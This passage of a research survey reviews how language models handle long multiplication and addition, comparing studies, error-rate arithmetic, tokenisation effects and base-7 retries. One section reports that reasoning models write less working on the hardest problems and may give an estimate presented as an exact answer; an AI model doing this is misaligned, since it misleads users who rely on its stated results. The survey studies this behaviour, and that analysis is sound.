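A 20-by-20 product takes 400 digit products. If neither number contains a zero, its load is 1,600, more than four times the load at which Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy started to fall. A perfect score on 20 problems doesn't establish perfect accuracy, though, because a model with a true accuracy of 86% at a given length would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty.

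All 13 of Mistral-Large-4's failures at 20 digits and all 18 of GLM-5.3's came from running out of tokens. The compact notation in which Deng, Choi and Shieber trained GPT-2 takes about three tokens per digit product, so a 20-digit problem should need about 1,200 tokens. These models used more than 25 times that without finishing. Gemma 4 31B gave complete but wrong answers in all 15 of its failures, so a larger token allowance would not have helped it, though it might have helped the other two models.

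In the same study, the strongest models made mistakes only on long additions. GPT-6.1 Sol got two of 20 sums wrong at 300 digits and one at 1,000 digits, while Claude Opus 5.5 got one wrong at 300 digits and three at 1,000. In each case the model finished well within its token allowance and didn't flag an error. These models can still make mistakes when a calculation is long enough, even if each step is easy. Mohsenvand didn't test products beyond 20 digits, and nobody has published a comparable test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 models.

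The comparison was meant as a baseline for Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, which also got every product right. Sketchpad uses a version of Qwen3.5 with only 0.8 billion parameters and extra training. Ordinary software lays the problem out on a sheet, shows the model three cells at a time and writes down the digits it returns. Because the software keeps track of the position and the intermediate results, Sketchpad's results aren't comparable with those of models that have to do this themselves. Without the sheet or the extra training, the same model got 15 of 20 products right with two-digit numbers, eight of 20 with four-digit numbers and none with numbers of six or more digits.

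### Which results can be compared

| Model | Date | Source | Written working | Trials | Longest length handled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and o1-mini | autumn 2024 | Deng | long, hidden | not stated | about 9 digits |
| o3-mini | early 2025 | Deng, as reported | long, hidden | not stated | about 13 digits |
| GPT-4o | April 2026 | Balter and colleagues | not reported | 10,000 shared problems | 3.6 digits (50% point) |
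| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | Balter and colleagues | not reported, probably little | 10,000 shared problems | 4.1 digits (50% point) |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Balter and colleagues | not reported, probably little | 10,000 shared problems | 4.2 digits (50% point) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | Balter and colleagues | long | extra run, loads up to 400 | 9.5 digits (first decline) |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 | June 2026 | *LLM Mental Math* | allowed | 5 tries at one product | 9 digits (longest tested) |
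| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | Baherwani and colleagues | none | 1,000 | 4 digits (98.5%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | October 2026 | Mohsenvand | up to 32,768 tokens | 20 per length | 20 digits (longest tested) |
| Mistral-Large-4 | October 2026 | Mohsenvand | up to 32,768 tokens | 20 per length | 15 digits (20 of 20) |

The two October 2026 rows are directly comparable because the prompt, problems and token allowance were the same. Deng's two rows are probably comparable too, if he used the same method for both. In Balter's test, the rows for GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 use the same problems and 50% mark, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's figure is a different measure, and the model's working was far longer.

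Comparisons between studies are much less reliable. The table has two results for GPT-5.5, a month apart. It is listed at four digits for immediate answers to random problems, and at nine digits for five attempts at a famous multiplication problem with working allowed.

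## The dispute over what the gains show, 2024 to 2026

People explain the improvement since GPT-4 in two ways. Under the slip explanation, models use a correct method but occasionally get a step wrong, so they fail more often on long problems, which have more steps. Under the shortcut explanation, models use methods that work only up to a certain length, and that length is greater for newer models. Deng leaned towards the shortcut explanation when he compared o1 with a high school student.

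The difference has practical consequences. Checking and retrying should catch most slips, but they won't help much if the method itself stops working.

### How slips add up

Suppose that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes n² steps, one for each digit product. Suppose also that a model gets each step wrong with the same probability p, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. Each step is right with probability 1 − p, so the whole product is right with probability

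accuracy = (1 − p)^(n²).

Accuracy is 50% when p = 1 − 0.5^(1/n²), which is roughly 0.69/n².

| Length at which accuracy is 50% | Digit products | Error rate per step | One error in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 16 | 4.2% | 24 steps |
| 9 digits | 81 | 0.85% | 117 steps |
| 13 digits | 169 | 0.41% | 244 steps |
| 20 digits | 400 | 0.17% | 578 steps |

This is illustrative arithmetic. Nobody measured these error rates, and a real calculation also has carries and additions that can go wrong.

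The AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar reasoning in 2023 to criticise language models, since even a small error rate ruins a long enough task. But Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that once a model is nearly always right on each step, a small further improvement lets it complete much longer tasks. For example, a model that halved its error rate per step could multiply thirteen-digit numbers about as accurately as it had multiplied nine-digit ones. The same arithmetic could explain why *Beyond Accuracy* found long numbers manageable in addition but not in multiplication. At 15 digits, an addition has 15 columns and a multiplication has 225 digit products, so an error rate of 1% per step would give 86% accuracy for addition and 10% for multiplication.

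Fewer slips can therefore explain the rising limits, but so can better shortcuts. How accuracy falls as the numbers get longer is more informative. If the error rate per step is constant, accuracy falls gradually. A model that scores 50% at a given length should score 84% at half that length and 6% at double. A model that scores 50% on nine-digit numbers should still score 42% on ten-digit numbers.

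The accuracy of GPT-4's direct answers fell much faster than that. Given its score of about 60% at three digits, the formula predicts about 40% at four digits and 24% at five, but GPT-4 scored about 6% and 0%. The formula also underestimates accuracy on easy problems. It predicts 75% for a five-digit number times a single digit, and GPT-4 got at least 94%. Slips at a constant rate don't explain this pattern, which isn't surprising, because a model that answers immediately has no written steps to follow.

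When GPT-4 wrote out its working, its accuracy also fell too steeply to be explained by a constant error rate per step. At a constant rate, accuracy of 77% at four digits would fall to 66% at five and 45% at seven, but Deng, Choi and Shieber measured 44% and 3%. To fit those scores, the error rate per step would have to rise from 1.6% at four digits to 6.9% at seven.

Results for newer reasoning models are closer to the formula, though the samples are small. In Mohsenvand's October 2026 test, Gemma 4 31B got nine of 20 products right at fifteen digits. From that score, the formula predicts about five of 20 at twenty digits, which matches Gemma's result, and 14 of 20 at ten digits, where Gemma got 19. For the four models with perfect scores at twenty digits, the formula gives only an upper limit on the error rate per digit product, which was probably below about 0.04%, or one in 2,700.

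### Error rates that rise along the way

The formula's weakest assumption is that the error rate stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

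Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B answering without written working, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would still have been at 86% after 15 turns.

To find out why accuracy fell over many turns, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier turns so that a chosen share of the totals were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier total was correct, so the length of the text had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong totals rose, and this also happened with larger models.

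This is the best argument for the slip explanation because it shows how accuracy can fall steeply even when a model has the correct procedure. It could also explain GPT-4's results with written working, where an early error stayed in the context for the rest of the calculation. Sinha and colleagues conclude that people often mistake failures of execution for failures of reasoning.

Reasoning models did much better on the task. Earlier mistakes didn't make them more error-prone, and they could carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage even four steps without written working, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 over 2,100, which is more than five times the number of digit products needed to multiply two 20-digit numbers. The comparison is loose because long multiplication also requires keeping many partial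 results in the right places.

Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of length. *R-Horizon* (2025) gave reasoning models several maths problems in a row. As the number of problems grew, the models' accuracy fell further below the theoretical accuracy. The 32-billion-parameter version of one model stayed accurate over more problems than the 7-billion version. Even DeepSeek-R1 used too many tokens on the early problems.

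### Effort or ability

A model can also fail because it doesn't carry out the calculation. o3-mini got 13-digit multiplication wrong until a LessWrong reader insisted that it work through the full algorithm. That single success might have been lucky, but it is evidence against the claim that such a model has no idea what a multiplication algorithm is. The reader thought o3-mini had at first either overestimated the accuracy of its estimate or not been aiming for an exact answer. Another reader suggested that reasoning models look for a hidden pattern because they are trained on clever maths puzzles, where a long brute-force calculation is usually the wrong approach.

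AI systems have since found new multiplication algorithms. OpenAI's preprint of 23 September 2026 describes one that needs fewer than n log n operations for very large n, but *What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) explains that it is useless at any practical size. The theoretical saving is also tiny. Even the slightly improved version in *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) lowers the exponent of log n only from 1 to about 0.99996. The discovery is strong evidence that AI systems know something about multiplication algorithms, but a model can know an algorithm and still make mistakes when carrying it out.

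The best-known evidence that reasoning models reduce their effort comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Apple researchers (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They gave models increasingly large versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy eventually fell to zero, and giving the models the algorithm didn't help. The models also wrote less working near the point where accuracy reached zero, although they had room for more.

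Dalton (2025), in *Replicating "The Illusion of Thinking" Paper with Simple Arithmetic*, looked for the same behaviour in multiplication. He gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet numbers of increasing length and varied its thinking budget, the limit on how many tokens it could use for working, from zero to about 16,000. Accuracy dropped abruptly as the numbers got longer. A larger budget moved the drop to longer numbers but left the shape of the curve largely unchanged. As the problems got harder, Claude wrote more up to a point, and then much less. This pattern was clearest at a budget of 4,096 tokens, where its working peaked at around 3,000 tokens, and less clear at the largest budget.

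Dalton concluded that reasoning models can't apply an algorithm to numbers of arbitrary length, and probably rely on heuristics that fail on long problems. The shape of his curves gives this some support. With a larger budget, the decline in accuracy moves to longer numbers but seems to keep its shape, whereas it should become more gradual if the budget only lowered a constant error rate. But length increases in whole digits, so each curve has few points on its slope, and a stretched curve would be hard to tell from a shifted one.

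The token counts are harder to interpret. Claude never used up its token budget. In the compact notation Deng, Choi and Shieber used for training, 3,000 tokens would cover about 1,000 digit products, enough to multiply two 31-digit numbers. Raising the budget from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy even though Claude still used fewer than 4,096. Dalton couldn't explain this because he didn't know how Claude's budget works. A larger budget might lead the model to use a more careful method from the start.

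These results show that Claude did less work on the hardest problems, but not that it couldn't do the work, because a model that gives an estimate may still be able to calculate the exact product. The difference matters little to someone who needs an exact answer, especially if the model presents its estimate as exact.

Dalton also cites research suggesting that Claude adds numbers by combining several heuristics. That doesn't settle the matter either, because a model could use heuristics for each small sum and still follow the school method overall, much as people recall times tables while doing long multiplication.

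*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply, written largely by Claude Opus, to the Apple paper, argues that the puzzle results partly reflect limits on output length, and that future tests should separate a model's understanding of an algorithm from its ability to write out every step. This objection is strong for the Tower of Hanoi, where the model had to list every move and n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. It is weaker for multiplication, because the product of two n-digit numbers has at most 2n digits and only the working gets long.

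By October 2026, low effort no longer explained most of the failures. On Mohsenvand's twenty-digit problems, Mistral-Large-4 and GLM-5.3 ran out of tokens, and Gemma 4 31B finished but made mistakes.

### Carrying and alignment errors in addition

Errors in addition are easier to interpret than errors in multiplication, because each wrong digit has fewer possible causes. In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study published in February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues tested models on 100 additions at every length from one digit to 100, and prompted them to write just the answer. Without a code tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most made noticeable errors at 20 digits.

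Misalignment and close carry errors together accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways before adding. For 555,555 + 123,456, it might add 5,555,550 and 123,456, which gives 5,679,006 instead of 679,011. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

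Close carry errors looked like independent slips. Bie and colleagues tested this on problems, typically about 75 digits long, with exactly 15 close carries. If a model independently gets each close carry wrong with probability p, it gets them all right with probability (1 − p)¹⁵, and the position of its first error follows a predictable distribution. The observed positions often matched this distribution closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models were less likely than predicted to go wrong on the last close carry, so the error rate wasn't quite constant.

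Most errors by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came from misaligning the numbers, and these errors are better evidence for the shortcut explanation. GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokens hold three digits each, so other lengths leave a shorter token at the end. When GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 misaligned the numbers, they most often shifted one by three digits, the size of a full token. Gemini and Gemma use one token per digit, and they usually shifted a number by one digit. A reliable column-by-column method wouldn't depend on how the digits are grouped. Bie and colleagues conclude that the models haven't learned a reliable way to add.

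That conclusion applies mainly to answers without written working. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, and none significantly improved accuracy, but they don't report a test in which models had to write out every column. In Mohsenvand's later test, which allowed long working, GPT-6.1 Sol got 18 of 20 sums right at 300 digits. The two studies used different models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the working.

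*The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes a more detailed account of carrying errors, in which a model tracks the carry as a noisy continuous quantity and then rounds it down to a whole number. If Φ is the true value, δ is the part after the decimal point and σ is the size of the noise, the chance that the result is too low is Q(δ/σ), where Q is the upper tail of the normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, for example, a value of 1.05 would fall below 1 about 31% of the time, while a value of 1.5 almost never would. Errors should therefore cluster where Φ is close to a whole number.

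Bolton and colleagues tried to apply the addition model to multiplication, which can be seen as repeated addition, but it fit poorly. For Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit by two-digit products, the best fit had an R² of −1.74, so it predicted the error rates worse than a flat line would. One likely reason is that carries vary much more in multiplication than in addition. In 99 × 99, the tens column alone adds up to 170 and carries 17. Accuracy still fell as the number of carries rose, though not in the way the addition model predicts.

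The result comes from small models answering immediately, so it is weak evidence of how a large reasoning model multiplies. But it is a reason not to assume that multiplication errors are independent slips like those in *AI-rithmetic*.

### Retries and base 7

Repeated attempts give a more direct test, since a model that has learned the method but sometimes slips should eventually get the answer right. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave eight open reasoning models 32 attempts at each problem. The problems involved adding and multiplying numbers of one to ten digits in base 10 and base 7, with 50 problems for each combination.

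Base 7 uses the digits 0 to 6 and carries at seven instead of ten. Five times four is two sevens and six, so you write 6 and carry 2. The rest of the school method stays the same, so someone who understands it needs only a new times table.

Every model solved every base-10 addition problem within 32 attempts. Base-7 multiplication was the hardest of the four tasks, and the models left an average of 40% of its problems unsolved. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output never got a base-7 product right at seven digits or more.

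Some failures did look like slips. A 14-billion-parameter model of the same family got only 14% of six-digit base-7 products right on the first attempt but solved 84% within 32 attempts. If every problem had been equally hard, it should have solved 99%, so some were much harder for it than others.

After 32 attempts per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model left 6% of three-digit base-7 products unsolved and 74% of four-digit ones. A drop of that size can occur even if the model's method doesn't suddenly fail at four digits. If all problems of the same length are equally hard, the three-digit result implies that about 8% of single attempts succeeded. The formula then predicts about 1% at four digits, which would leave 67% of problems unsolved after 32 attempts.

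By the same calculation, the model's error rate is about 24% per digit product, far too high for these errors to be occasional slips. A model that had fully learned the general method should cope better with a new times table, so the base-7 results support the view that these models' skill depends heavily on familiar numbers. However, the models may have converted the numbers to base 10 and back, which would add many steps. Liu and colleagues also caution that 32 failed attempts don't prove a model could never solve a problem.
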